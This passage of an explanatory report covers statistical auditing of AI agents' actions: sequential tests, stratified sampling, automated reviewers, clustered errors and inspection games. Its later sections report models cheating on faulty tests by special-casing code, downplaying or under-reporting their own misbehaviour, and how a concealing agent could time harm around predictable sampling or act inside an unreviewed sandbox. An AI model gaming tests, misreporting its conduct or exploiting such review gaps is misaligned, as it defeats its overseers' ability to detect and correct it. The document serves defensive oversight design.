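The fixed plan could also stop at its third harmful action, which would cut the average number of actions reviewed at the limit rate to about 2,900. The test therefore saves more time on good agents, which pass in 12 working days on average instead of 17 or 18. An unlucky run can still take longer than the fixed plan because the test has no maximum length. If reviewers miss some harm, the company should replace p1 and p2 with p1 × d and p2 × d, as it does for a fixed plan.

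### Estimates that people can check every day

A manager may prefer to watch a running estimate of the harmful-action rate and act once it looks bad. Ordinary statistical methods are not valid for this. A 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate if it is calculated once, at a time chosen in advance, but recalculating it every day gives it many chances to be wrong. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that a person who keeps checking an ordinary significance test is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

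In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027) ran 200 streams of agent results and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every result, up to 3,000 results per stream. All of the intervals contained the true success rate in only 53.5% of the streams.

A confidence sequence solves the problem by giving a series of intervals, one after each result, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. In the same experiment, it succeeded in 99.5% of the streams. Its intervals were wider, so a company using one needs more data to reach a firm conclusion.

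The interval is based on imaginary gamblers, one for each possible rate. Each starts with $1 and bets against their assigned rate as results arrive. If that rate is the true one, the gambler can expect no profit and, by a theorem known as Ville's inequality, has at most a 5% chance of ever holding $20. The interval consists of the rates whose gamblers have not reached $20, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever excluding the true rate.

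Wald's ratio is one such gambler's fortune. If the true rate is 0.01%, the average multiplier is 0.9999 × 0.9991 + 0.0001 × 10, which is 1. The company could therefore raise an alarm whenever the ratio reaches 20. If the true rate stayed at 0.01%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm would be at most 5%, even if someone checked the ratio after every action for years.

This alarm reacts more slowly after a long good record. After 10,000 harmless sampled actions in a row, the gambler has about a hundredth of a cent left. If the agents then started taking harmful actions, reviewers would have to find at least six of them before the ratio reached 20.

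A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this by never letting the ratio fall below 1. Hryniewicz recommends such methods for continuous inspection because they react quickly. With the same threshold of 20, the company's chart would signal if reviewers found two harmful actions within about 1,790 sampled ones. At the limit rate, a signal would take about six working days on average. However, the chart does not limit the lifetime chance of a false alarm to 5%, so the company would have to accept a false alarm about once every 200 working days at the acceptable rate.

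Zhou and colleagues keep that limit by dividing the first dollar among many gamblers who start betting at different times. A gambler who starts shortly before the agents turn bad has lost little money betting against them while they were good. But each gambler starts with only a fraction of a dollar and so has to multiply it further to reach the threshold.

Ameur and colleagues warn that their confidence sequence needs a stable target, such as one unchanged agent working on independently drawn tasks. It does not cover agent updates or groups of related tasks. The company should start a new sequence with each model version.

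### An adaptive audit of clinical notes

The same mathematics lets an auditor use earlier findings to choose what to check next. Zhou and colleagues tested this in May 2026 on a language model that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing or substance use, from clinical notes. People had already labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The model matched the human labels in 88% of comparisons overall, but in only 58% in its worst category.

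The audit tested whether the model's accuracy fell below 83% in any group that made up at least 5% of the cases. An automated auditor revealed one human label at a time, predicted where the model was weak and drew the next case from there. It learned to concentrate on the categories with low accuracy, although it wasn't given the categories. The most effective version combined betting strategies that started at different times and adjusted their bets to the estimated failure rate. Only an auditor given the weak categories from the start needed fewer labels to show that the model had a weak group.

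An audit like this cannot estimate the overall error rate, because the auditor deliberately looks for bad cases. Passing also proves little if the auditor is weak. In a separate test with exam questions, Zhou and colleagues gave a model a known weakness in chemistry, and auditors that followed a plan fixed in advance often passed the model.

The company could supplement its random sample with an adaptive audit that looks for a tool or type of task with an unusually high rate of harm. This would need more reviews than the clinical audit did, because failures are much rarer among the agent's actions. If the limit were 0.1%, showing that one kind of action was harmful 1% of the time would typically take a few hundred reviews of such actions.

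### Reviews that are still unfinished

All of these methods use results in the order the actions were sampled, but reviews do not always finish in that order. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated the consequences in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*. In their experiment, a company compares four versions of a service, and human auditors check a share of the outputs. The company may stop once it is 95% confident that one version is within five percentage points of the best. Auditors take five times as long to review a failure as a success.

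The table shows results when outputs arrived at the faster of two rates. Load is the work sent to the auditors divided by their capacity. Each row covers 200 runs of up to 20,000 outputs.

| Auditors | Share of outputs audited | Load | Runs that reached a conclusion | Average reviews unfinished at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 114% | 165 | 821 |
| 1 | 70% | 200% | 16 | 6,976 |
| 1 | 100% | 286% | 0 | 13,005 |
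| 2 | 40% | 57% | 183 | 2 |
| 2 | 70% | 100% | 200 | 77 |
| 2 | 100% | 143% | 169 | 5,177 |

With one auditor, requesting more reviews produced fewer conclusions because the useful evidence was stuck in the queue. With two auditors, auditing 70% of outputs worked better than auditing 40%, so a larger sample helps as long as the team can keep up. The exact numbers depend on the invented review times and success rates.

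The invented company could make the same mistake. Its reviewers check 600 held actions a day, which leaves them time for at most 600 sampled ones. If it sampled 1,000 a day, 4,000 would be waiting after ten days, and reviewers working in order would have reached only the actions from day six. Clearing those 4,000 would take almost seven days. If a new fault then began causing 100 harmful actions a day, it would cause about 670 before reviewers opened the first sampled action that could reveal it. If a backlog forms, software can cancel some waiting reviews at random. Reviewers should not choose which ones to drop, since they would probably drop the difficult ones.

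Unfinished reviews can also bias the estimate. Suppose reviewers clear harmless actions the same day but take two more days to confirm a harmful one, because someone has to ask the user. After five days, the harmful actions from the last two days are still unconfirmed, so an estimate from all finished reviews would be 0.06% when the true rate was 0.1%. After ten days it would still be only 0.08%.

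Ao and colleagues avoid this bias by using results only up to the first review that is still unfinished. In the example, the company would use the results from the first three days and ignore the harmless results from the last two. The estimate would be unbiased but two days old, and one forgotten review could stop it from updating indefinitely.

A company that cannot wait for every review to finish can calculate the rate of harmful actions twice, counting the actions with unfinished reviews first as harmless and then as harmful. If a sample of 3,600 actions contains two confirmed harmful actions and three with unfinished reviews, the rate in the sample is between 0.06% and 0.14%. Under a plan that permits two harmful actions, the company cannot accept the lot until someone finishes those three reviews.

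## Checking risky actions more often than routine ones

In a simple random sample, every action that ran without approval has the same chance of selection, whether it renamed a file or deleted a database. The invented company's 3,600 sampled actions per ten-day lot therefore include only three or four harmful ones on average. Reviewers would find more harmful actions if they checked risky-looking ones more often. The company could still estimate the overall harmful-action rate if it knows each action's chance of selection and corrects for the differences.

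### Sampling each group at its own rate

Stratified sampling divides the actions into groups and takes a separate random sample from each. The company could form the groups from the risk scores it already uses to decide which actions to hold. Suppose reviewers make no mistakes, and the 994,000 actions that ran without approval in a ten-day lot divide as follows.

| Group | Actions | Harmful actions | Harmful-action rate |
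|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 50,000 | 500 | 1% |
| Low score | 944,000 | 500 | 0.05% |

If reviewers check 600 high-score and 3,000 low-score actions, each high-score action they check stands for 83 actions and each low-score one for 315. These weights are the inverse of the sampling fraction f in each group, so

estimated number of harmful actions = sum of 1/f over all harmful actions found

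Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. If reviewers find six harmful high-score actions and one harmful low-score action, the estimate is 6 × 83.3 + 314.7, or about 815 harmful actions, a rate of 0.08%. Without the weights, the estimated rate would be 7 in 3,600, or 0.19%.

*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) uses the same method to check an automated scorer. People reviewed all 23 of one model's most suspicious outputs and a random 20 of the other 61. Each of the 23 counted as one output, and each of the 20 counted as 3.05 to represent all 61.

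The scores don't have to be accurate, because poor scores make an estimate less precise without biasing it. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped language models' answers by how confident the models said they were. The models were often badly overconfident, but the estimates were still sound because selection within each group was random and the weights were correct.

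### Dividing the reviews between the groups

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman published a rule for getting the most precise estimate from a fixed number of checks. Suppose that reviewers check n_h of the N_h actions in group h, where the harmful-action rate is p_h. The group then adds about N_h² × S_h² / n_h to the variance of the estimated total, where S_h = √(p_h(1 − p_h)). One more review in the group reduces the variance by about N_h² × S_h² / n_h². The best division makes this reduction the same in every group, which happens when n_h is proportional to N_h × S_h:

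n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_k S_k

When harm is rare, S_h is close to √p_h. High-score actions are 19 times as likely to be harmful as low-score ones, so reviewers should check them about √19, or 4.4, times as often. The formula gives about 670 high-score and 2,930 low-score reviews.

The table compares other ways to divide the 3,600 reviews. The true total is 1,000, and the standard error is the typical size of the random error in estimates of it.

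| High-score reviews | Low-score reviews | Harmful actions found, on average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 (simple random sample) | 3,419 | 3.6 | 525 |
| 600 | 3,000 | 7.6 | 446 |
| 1,800 | 1,800 | 19 | 525 |
| 3,000 | 600 | 30 | 891 |

The 600–3,000 split is very close to Neyman's optimum and as precise as a simple random sample of about 5,000. An equal split is no more precise than a simple random sample of 3,600, but it finds five times as many harmful actions to undo. Putting most of the reviews into the high-score group finds even more, but it makes the estimate imprecise because each harmful action found in the low-score group then counts as 1,573.

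Choi and colleagues tested different ways of dividing an audit sample among confidence groups, using GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The model had answered 80.54% of the questions correctly. They simulated an audit of 200 answers 5,000 times. The typical error was 4.56 percentage points when they took equal numbers from each group, 2.46 when they sampled in proportion to group size, and 2.41 with Neyman's division. By the standard formula, a simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so taking equal numbers from each group was worse than not stratifying at all. Neyman's rule added little to proportional sampling in that test, but it helps the company more because its two groups have such different rates.

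### When a group's estimated rate is zero

Neyman's formula requires the harmful-action rate in each group, which is what the company is trying to find out. The company would naturally use the rate from the previous lot instead, but 3,000 checks of low-score actions would find nothing harmful about 20% of the time. The estimated S_h for that group would then be zero, and the formula would assign it no reviews, even though it contains 95% of the company's actions. Without reviews of that group, the company could not discover and correct the mistake.

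Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, studies the same problem in experiments where a small pilot determines how many people receive a treatment. With pilots of 30 people, Neyman's formula had an infinite average loss of precision in six of nine simulated cases because it sometimes left the treatment or control group empty.

Several simple remedies exist. *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots* (2022) describes a version that divides the sample equally whenever an estimated variance is zero. Choi and colleagues add half a case to the count, so x findings in m checks give a rate of (x + ½)/(m + 1). Yamin calculates a confidence interval for each standard deviation and puts its midpoint into Neyman's formula. The table shows the result of each rule after a lot in which reviewers found six harmful actions in 600 high-score checks and none in 3,000 low-score ones.

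| Rule | Low-score reviews in the next lot |
|---|---|
| Neyman's formula with the estimated rates | 0 |
| Equal division | 1,800 |
| Half a case added | about 2,530 |
| Midpoint of the interval | about 2,700 |
| Neyman's formula with the true rates | about 2,930 |

### How much harm a clean sample can miss

Suppose reviewers check 3,000 of one day's 94,400 low-score actions, make no mistakes and find nothing harmful. The 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful actions is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which allows about 94 harmful actions in the group. That is nearly as many harmful actions as the company's agents normally take in a day. Even if reviewers also checked all 5,000 high-score actions, they could not rule out about 94 more harmful ones in the low-score group.

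The group that seems safest can therefore contribute most of the uncertainty because it is so large. To bring the limit down to ten harmful actions, reviewers would have to check about 24,400 low-score actions a day. The company doesn't have enough reviewer time to check even 3,000 a day, which would take 100 hours. If it spreads the 3,000 checks over a ten-day lot, the limit on the rate is still 0.1%, but that means up to 944 harmful actions among the lot's 944,000 low-score actions.

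Reviewers can sample actions with low risk scores at a lower rate, but never at zero, because if they checked none of these actions, they would have no way to estimate how many were harmful.

The limit rises further when reviewers miss harmful actions. If they detect half of them, the limit for the day is about 189 instead of 94. Detection may also be worst in this group. If the detection rate were 5%, as it was for the dangerous commands that Anthropic's classifier allowed, the limit would be nearly 1,900. The company therefore needs seeded test actions in both groups to measure detection, and it should divide the weight of each finding by the detection probability for its group.

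### Adding an automated reviewer's verdicts

People can check only a sample, but an automated reviewer can check every action. The trial audit in *LatentRiskBench* took a median of 0.43 seconds per action. Suppose that the company runs a new automated reviewer on every action that ran without approval. From here on, d and e are its own detection and false-alarm probabilities, here 80% and 0.4%, and r is the share of actions it flags. The Rogan–Gladen correction, described earlier for human reviewers, applies here too:

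p = (r − e) / (d − e)

The company knows r almost exactly, because it comes from all 994,000 actions, but it has to estimate d and e from human checks. With 1,000 harmful actions in the lot, r is 0.48%. The estimated rate is again very sensitive to e. It is 0.10% if e is 0.40%, but only 0.04% if e is 0.45%.

Prediction-powered inference uses the same human checks in another way. It starts from the share the automated reviewer flags and subtracts the average amount by which its verdicts exceed the human ones in a random sample:

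p = r − (flagged in the sample − harmful in the sample) / n

If the automated reviewer flags 17 of 3,600 sampled actions and people find four harmful, the estimate is 0.48% − 13/3,600, or 0.12%. This method doesn't require separate estimates of d and e. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples with the same human labels, this method is more precise than the correction formula unless the automated reviewer is perfect.

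Prediction-powered inference can still be less precise than an estimate made without the automated reviewer, because about five in six of the flagged actions are false alarms and the method counts each flag as one harmful action before correcting the total. A tuned version, PPI++, gives each flag a smaller weight, here about one sixth.

| Method, with 3,600 human reviews per lot | Standard error, in harmful actions |
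|---|---|
| Correction formula | about 1,340 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1,071 |
| Human reviews alone | 525 |
| PPI++ | 489 |
| Separate samples of flagged and unflagged actions | 264 |

Even PPI++ only slightly reduces the number of human reviews the company needs. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) shows that automated ratings can cut the human reviews needed from n to no fewer than n(1 − R²), where R is the correlation between automated and human ratings. In one of Kim's examples, R² is 0.70, and 2,000 automated ratings cut the human reviews needed from 200 to 65. The company's R² is only 0.13, because false alarms outnumber real detections. If e fell from 0.4% to 0.01%, R² would rise to 0.71.

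A small human sample also makes it hard to choose the weight for PPI++. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that PPI++ is worse than human labels alone if the correlation is too low for the number of labels. For normally distributed data with n labels, the correlation R has to exceed about 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels. The company has many more labels than that, but only three or four of them are for harmful actions, so its estimate of the weight would be unreliable. Using the same labels to set the weight and estimate the rate can also make the result look more precise than it is. The company can avoid this by splitting the labels in half and using each half to set the weight for the other.

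In the last row of the table, the automated verdicts are used as risk scores. Reviewers check 400 of about 4,800 flagged actions and 3,200 of about 989,000 unflagged ones, which is close to Neyman's division. This works much better than a simple random sample of the same size, which would contain only about 17 flagged actions. However, the standard error of 264 is an average over many lots. In about half of them, reviewers would find nothing harmful among the 3,200 unflagged actions they checked, and the upper limit for unflagged actions alone would be about 930 harmful ones.

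### How much automated judges have saved

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* also compares the methods on people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. With human labels for a tenth of the comparisons, or 40 to 50 per pair of chatbots, the correction formula gave 90% intervals 76 to 96 percentage points wide, while PPI++ gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide. The ordinary formula applied to the human labels alone would give an interval about 25 points wide, so the automated judges apparently added little.

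Choi and colleagues compared the correction formula with a simple random human audit. Eight models judged one another's answers, making 56 pairs. Using a judge reduced the human labels needed in only six pairs on text questions from MMLU-Pro, and in none on image questions from MMMU-Pro. In the best case, GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a direct audit needed 1.45 times as many human labels as using the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct audit. When most answers are correct, a judge that accepts nearly everything can be right most of the time even though it barely distinguishes good answers from bad.

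When the cost of running the judge is included, the six favourable pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a break-even price, which ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. This comparison still favours the judge, because it leaves out the work of finding enough wrong answers to measure the judge's errors. However, it tests the least precise of the three correction methods, and PPI++ might do better. The invented company would need about six times as many human labels with its automated reviewer as without it, according to Choi and colleagues' formula.

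### Error rates that change from one agent to another

If the company already knew d and e exactly, the correction formula would have a standard error of only about 87 harmful actions, lower than that of any method in the table. But measuring an automated reviewer once, with a large set of human labels, may not give results that hold for every agent. Ameur and colleagues show that a reviewer's accuracy depends on features of the work it reads, such as how long the agent worked and which tools it used, and agents differ in these respects.

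Suppose that the company measured d₀ and e₀ on one agent, but that the true values for another are d and e. The estimate for the second agent is then wrong by

[p(d − d₀) + (1 − p)(e − e₀)] / (d₀ − e₀)

When harm is rare, the second term matters most. For example, say the true rate of harm is 0.1%, the detection rate d₀ is 80% and the false-alarm rate e₀ is 0.4%. If the new agent's work triggers false alarms 0.6% of the time, the estimate is 0.35%. If the false-alarm rate stays at 0.4% but d falls to 40%, the estimate is 0.05%. In a company with two agents, either error could make the safer one look more dangerous.

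Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a collection of expert-labelled records of web agents' work. One judge recognised 84% of successes among the shortest third of the records, but only 18% among the longest. Length may not be the cause, since long tasks differ in other ways. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a similar contrast on biology questions, where one judge's d − e was 0.53 for one language model's answers and 0.18 for another's. In one of the paper's comparisons, sharing error rates between models gave a confident result in the wrong direction.

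In Ameur and colleagues' test with four agents, the correction formula with borrowed error rates was wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 runs. Methods that used a random human audit of each agent had an average error below 0.3 points. The data were partly simulated, so the size of the difference may not carry over to live agents.

Solving this by labelling more of the first agent's work takes many human labels. In another simulation, Ameur and colleagues sorted records into 48 types by length, task and use of tools. With 600 human labels, only 21% of the new agent's work belonged to types with enough labels to measure the judge's errors. Even with 4,800 labels, the typical error was 7.7 points, compared with about 2 points when people checked a random 12% of the new agent's own work.

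They propose the following audit:

1. Decide which tasks the estimate should cover, and let the automated judge assess all of the agent's work on them.
2. Have people check a random pilot sample, in which every record has a known chance of selection above a fixed minimum.
3. Use the pilot to see where the judge is unreliable, then draw a second random sample that concentrates on the most uncertain types. No type may fall below the minimum.
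4. Predict the outcome of every record from the judge's verdict and the record's features, and correct the predictions with the human labels.

If nobody can audit the new agent and earlier labels do not cover its kind of work, they recommend reporting a range instead of a single estimate.

The estimate in the final step is the average, over all records, of

m + (R/φ)(y − m)

Here m is the predicted chance of harm, φ is the record's chance of selection, R is 1 if a person checked the record and 0 otherwise, and y is 1 if that person found harm and 0 otherwise. On average, the second term cancels any error in m, so the estimate is unbiased even with a bad model, as long as the prediction for a record doesn't use that record's own human label. If m is always 0, the formula is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. If m is the automated verdict and φ is the same for every record, it is prediction-powered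 inference.

The minimum chance of selection keeps Neyman's formula from failing at zero and limits the weight of any one finding. At the company, a minimum of 0.3% would keep any finding from counting as more than 333 harmful actions, but it would use nearly 3,000 of the 3,600 reviews in each lot.

Ameur and colleagues treat the human labels as correct, so the company still has to divide the estimate by its reviewers' detection probability. This probability may differ between agents, so seeded test actions should come from the work of the agent under review.

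## When harmful actions come in clusters or are hidden on purpose

Agents often make the same mistakes, because thousands of sessions run on the same model with the same standing instructions and tools. If a backup tool silently fails, every later deletion that relies on it becomes harmful. Some harm is also deliberate, and whoever is behind it may adapt to the inspections. Most of the formulas so far instead treat harmful actions as independent accidents.

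### Errors that repeat within a session

An agent that misreads a request at the start of a session may take twenty harmful actions in a row, because each step depends on the ones before it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) says that correlated errors like these can make an estimate look more precise than it is, even when the estimate is usable.

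Statisticians measure the similarity of actions within a session with the intraclass correlation, r. It is 0 if the actions are independent and 1 if the actions in each session are either all harmful or all harmless. When harm is rare, r is roughly the chance that a second action from a session is harmful if the first one is.

Suppose reviewers read k actions from each session, and let S² be the variance of a single action. If the actions were independent, the number of harmful ones among the k would have a variance of kS². Correlation adds rS² for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs, which multiplies the variance by the design effect:

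design effect = 1 + (k − 1)r

With k = 20 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 10.5, so a sample of 3,000 actions in 150 whole sessions gives only as much information as about 286 independent actions.

Values of r near 0.5 are plausible. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks for AI agents. Those figures describe repeated runs of the same task, not actions within one session, so a company should estimate r from its own reviews. Decisions in studies of reviewers can also be correlated. Each participant in the approval-screen experiment made 12 decisions, so Hossain and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between scenarios.

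Hedt-Gauthier, Mitsunaga and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling*, warn that ignoring clustering can push both the producer's and the consumer's risk above their targets. They calculate the true risks with the beta-binomial distribution, in which the defect rate varies from one cluster to the next. The invented company's plan, which samples 6,296 actions and allows at most two harmful ones, was meant to reject 3% of lots at the acceptable rate of 0.01% and accept 5% at the limit rate of 0.1%. If reviewers filled that sample with 315 whole sessions of 20 actions, and r were 0.5, the plan would reject 6% of lots at the acceptable rate and accept 49% at the limit rate.

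Reading further into the same sessions helps very little. At r = 0.5, 150 sessions of any length give no more information than 300 independent actions (150/0.5). Under a similar rule for acceptance plans from Hedt-Gauthier and colleagues, the number of clusters must be at least r times the sample size that would be enough without clustering. In their example, a check of household records kept by health workers in Rwanda, 20 households would be enough without clustering. With r at 0.1, inspectors would need 30 households in total if they visited those of five health workers, and 136 if they visited those of only two.

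### Sampling actions or sessions

A simple random sample of single actions avoids most of the trouble that clusters cause. If reviewers draw 3,600 actions from a lot of a million, nearly all of them come from different sessions. The formulas for accepting a lot still hold, because they rely on random selection, not on the agents making independent mistakes. But a clean lot is weak evidence about the next one if a single broken tool could suddenly raise the harmful-action rate.

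Reading two or more actions from one session does save time, since the reviewer already knows the user's request. Suppose reading the request and history takes 90 seconds, and judging each action takes another 30. The table shows what reviewers could cover in 120 hours.

| Actions read per session | Sessions | Actions | Worth in independent actions, r = 0.5 | Worth in independent actions, r = 0.05 |
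|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 2,880 | 5,760 | 3,840 | 5,490 |
| 8 | 1,309 | 10,470 | 2,330 | 7,760 |
| 20 | 626 | 12,520 | 1,190 | 6,420 |

Reviewers should read one or two actions before moving on if harm is strongly clustered, and about eight if it is only weakly clustered.

Repeated errors also undermine the correction for missed harm, whichever way the company samples. The company raised one sample from 2,995 actions to 5,990 because its reviewers catch only half of the harmful actions they see. That works if they have a 50% chance of catching each one. But suppose they always recognise half of the *kinds* of error and never recognise the other half. If a lot contains harmful actions at the limit rate and all of them are copies of one error, the plan nearly always rejects the lot when reviewers recognise that error and always accepts it when they don't.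 About half of such lots would pass, whatever the sample size. Reviewers with different expertise might recognise different errors, so it is worth having more than one of them review each kind of work.

### Harm that builds up over several steps

Whole sessions are still necessary for harm that no single action reveals. In the invoice scenario described earlier, only the file's history showed that sending it would break the user's restriction. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, as opposed to a local one that is evident from the proposed action. They argue that a reviewer needs to see four things:

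1. The user's original restriction, word for word.
2. The exact tool, file and recipient, taken from the system's own record and not from the agent's description. If these change after approval, someone has to check the action again.
3. The combined effect of this action and the earlier steps, in one statement. In the invoice case, it would explain that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer then judges whether that breaks the restriction.
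4. Links to the recorded events behind each part of the statement, with any missing evidence marked as missing.

To produce the third item, software has to track where each file came from. When an agent reads several files and then writes a new one, Hossain and colleagues' monitor treats the new file as possibly containing material from all of them. It then classifies the next action as allowed, a violation or unknown.

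In a test with scripted cases, the monitor flagged 95% of local violations and 86% of cumulative ones. It flagged only 20% of the cumulative violations without its memory of earlier steps, 38% without the user's restriction, and 64% when part of the log was missing. In a separate test with two small models under attack, blocking every action that the monitor classed as a violation or unknown reduced the runs with unauthorised effects from 110 of 240 to 13. Completed legitimate tasks fell from 214 to 206 of 240. The attacks came from only 24 templates the researchers had written, so real attacks may be harder to stop. Hossain and colleagues also warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead the reviewer.

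The screen for sampled actions should show the same four items. Sampling whole sessions can also miss harm that spans more than one session. For example, an agent can create a file in one session and send it in another, so reviewers need the file's history from every session that touched it. If reviewers who make no mistakes find no harm in 150 random sessions, the company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 2% of its sessions contain any.

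### A simple inspection game

Quality control assumes that defects are accidents. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes quality control from inspection games, in which someone breaks the rules deliberately and plans with the inspector in mind. The theory of inspection games grew out of arms control in the 1960s. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes the problem as a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data.

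In the simplest version, an offender gains b if a harmful action goes unnoticed and loses L if someone catches it. Here L is the offender's loss, not the company's. If a share f of actions is inspected at random and reviewers have a detection probability d, the offender can expect to gain

(1 − fd) × b − fd × L

This is zero when

f × d = b / (b + L)

Once the chance of inspection times d reaches that level, harm no longer has an expected gain. For example, a passenger who dodges a €3 fare saves €3 if not caught, but a €60 fine leaves them €57 worse off than if they had bought a ticket. If inspectors catch every fare dodger they check, they have to check 3/60, or 5%, of passengers.

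| Loss if caught, compared with the gain | Chance of a catch that removes the profit | Share of actions to inspect if d is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 100% |
| 10 times | 9% | 18% |
| 100 times | 1% | 2% |
| 550 times | 0.18% | 0.36% |

The invented company samples 0.36% of the actions that run without approval, so with a d of 50% it could deter only someone who stood to lose about 550 times what they might gain. For held actions, a loss equal to the gain is enough. Deterrence is also easier when the offender needs many harmful actions. Over 100 such actions, the chance of catching at least one is about 17%, so a loss of five times the gain would be enough. Guo and colleagues rely on this when they assume that a dishonest AI provider has to cheat on many requests to make it worthwhile, but stealing a password may take only one action.

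The formula does not show that deterrence can be unstable. When nobody misbehaves, inspection seems unnecessary, but if the company stops inspecting, causing harm becomes worthwhile again. The usual solution is for the inspector to announce an inspection rate and commit to it. Commitment matters more when inspections can produce false alarms. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, shows that if false alarms are possible and the inspector remains free to skip inspections, consistently legal behaviour is no longer an equilibrium, meaning that at least one side would do better by changing its strategy. Legal behaviour can be an equilibrium again if the inspector publicly commits to a suitable procedure.

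### Why selection must be unpredictable

A company can safely publish how many actions it inspects, but not which ones. In 1997, Munich's treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus calculates that the city was checking roughly the right share of passengers and suggests that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the check.

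An offender can also count inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector who must spread a fixed number of visits over a longer period, while the other side sees each visit. The published version (Von Stengel, 2016) shows that if the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain. Once they run out, nothing deters it. If the company's reviewers always took their 360 sampled actions from the morning's log, an agent could act harmfully in the afternoon with no risk of being sampled. Drawing the sample after the actions have run solves this, because the sample has not yet been chosen when an agent acts.

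The choice of which actions to inspect should not depend entirely on what the agent reports, either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, had language models report how much each part of a question influenced their answer. A verifier could check only some of the parts, by changing each one and seeing whether the answer changed. If the verifier concentrated on the parts a model called important, the model could avoid a check by calling a part unimportant. Under that rule, a simulated agent that maximised its score reported 37% of the influences as zero. When the verifier reserved 10% of the same checking budget for parts chosen regardless of the report, about 98% of the simulated reports were truthful. This is another reason for a company to keep a minimum sampling rate for every group. The company also should not base risk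 scores only on the agent's description of its work.

Some groups need more than the minimum number of reviews. Avenhaus notes that in arms control models, inspection has to be heaviest where a violation would be most profitable. A sampling plan that minimises statistical error may put too few reviews there because it leaves out what an offender stands to gain.

### Whether deterrence can work on an AI model

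The threshold assumes someone with something to lose. An outsider who plants instructions in a web page for an agent to find may lose very little when a reviewer catches the result, and can try again. L is then close to zero and b/(b + L) is close to 1, so no realistic amount of inspection deters the outsider. The company has to block such attacks or hold the actions they need.

It is unclear what would count as a loss for the model itself. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply the economics of crime to AI without assuming that a model thinks about punishment, treating an incentive as a training signal that makes a behaviour more or less likely. They train one model to solve problems and another to decide when to audit the answers. In the equilibrium of their basic game, a harsher penalty for the solver reduces how often the auditor checks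 but does not increase the share of good answers, so they keep adjusting the rewards during training. On programming tasks, this reduced false answers from a small model by up to 52%. But a company that rents a finished model usually does not retrain it after each harmful action it catches, so its inspections create no such incentive.

Telling a model about inspection might still change its behavior. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 60 programming tasks with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Any pass was therefore a cheat, and the model always cheated by writing code to fit the test. Ghosh then added one sentence to the instructions.

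| Sentence added | Tasks on which the model cheated, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the session | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| The session is recorded | 6 |
| Do not write special cases to pass tests | 1 |

The most effective sentence did not mention inspection. In a further test, Ghosh gave the model a second command line and falsely described it as unrecorded. The model cheated on four tasks, compared with six when it had only the notice about recording, and it never used the second command line to cheat. If it had been avoiding detection, we would expect it to have cheated there. Ghosh concludes that avoidance of a particular detector does not explain the results well, though they cannot separate the effect of being reminded of the rule from that of expecting to be caught. The findings come from one model and one kind of cheating, but adding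 a clear rule to an agent's instructions takes almost no effort.

Telling models that they are being monitored does not seem to make them more open. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), models given hints mentioned them in 20.7% of trials, and in 21.8% when told that their reasoning was being observed, a difference that could easily be chance.

A company also cannot rely on agents to report themselves. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave four models a tool for reporting their own misbehaviour to an AI or human monitor. When using it was optional, the models reported about 16% of the cases that warranted it. Requiring or rewarding reports produced many more, but the models classed almost all the reported misbehaviour as minor and none as severe. One model reported a severe case but described it as minor. Given a choice of monitors,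 the models mostly picked the AI or a junior human and almost never the most senior human. Asking directly may work better. Ghosh requested a final report after each task, and in all 55 cheating runs of the main study the model admitted what it had done. Sonnet had not volunteered this in any of its 47 cheating runs. The tasks were simple and the request invited disclosure, so such reports are a useful addition to random inspection but not a replacement for it.

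### What concealment does to the guarantees

OpenAI does not claim that its automated reviewer can stop a model that hides its intentions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or act inside the sandbox, where its actions are never reviewed. They recommend additional safeguards, including monitoring the model's written reasoning. Human approval has the same two gaps, and a higher volume of requests can also tire human reviewers.

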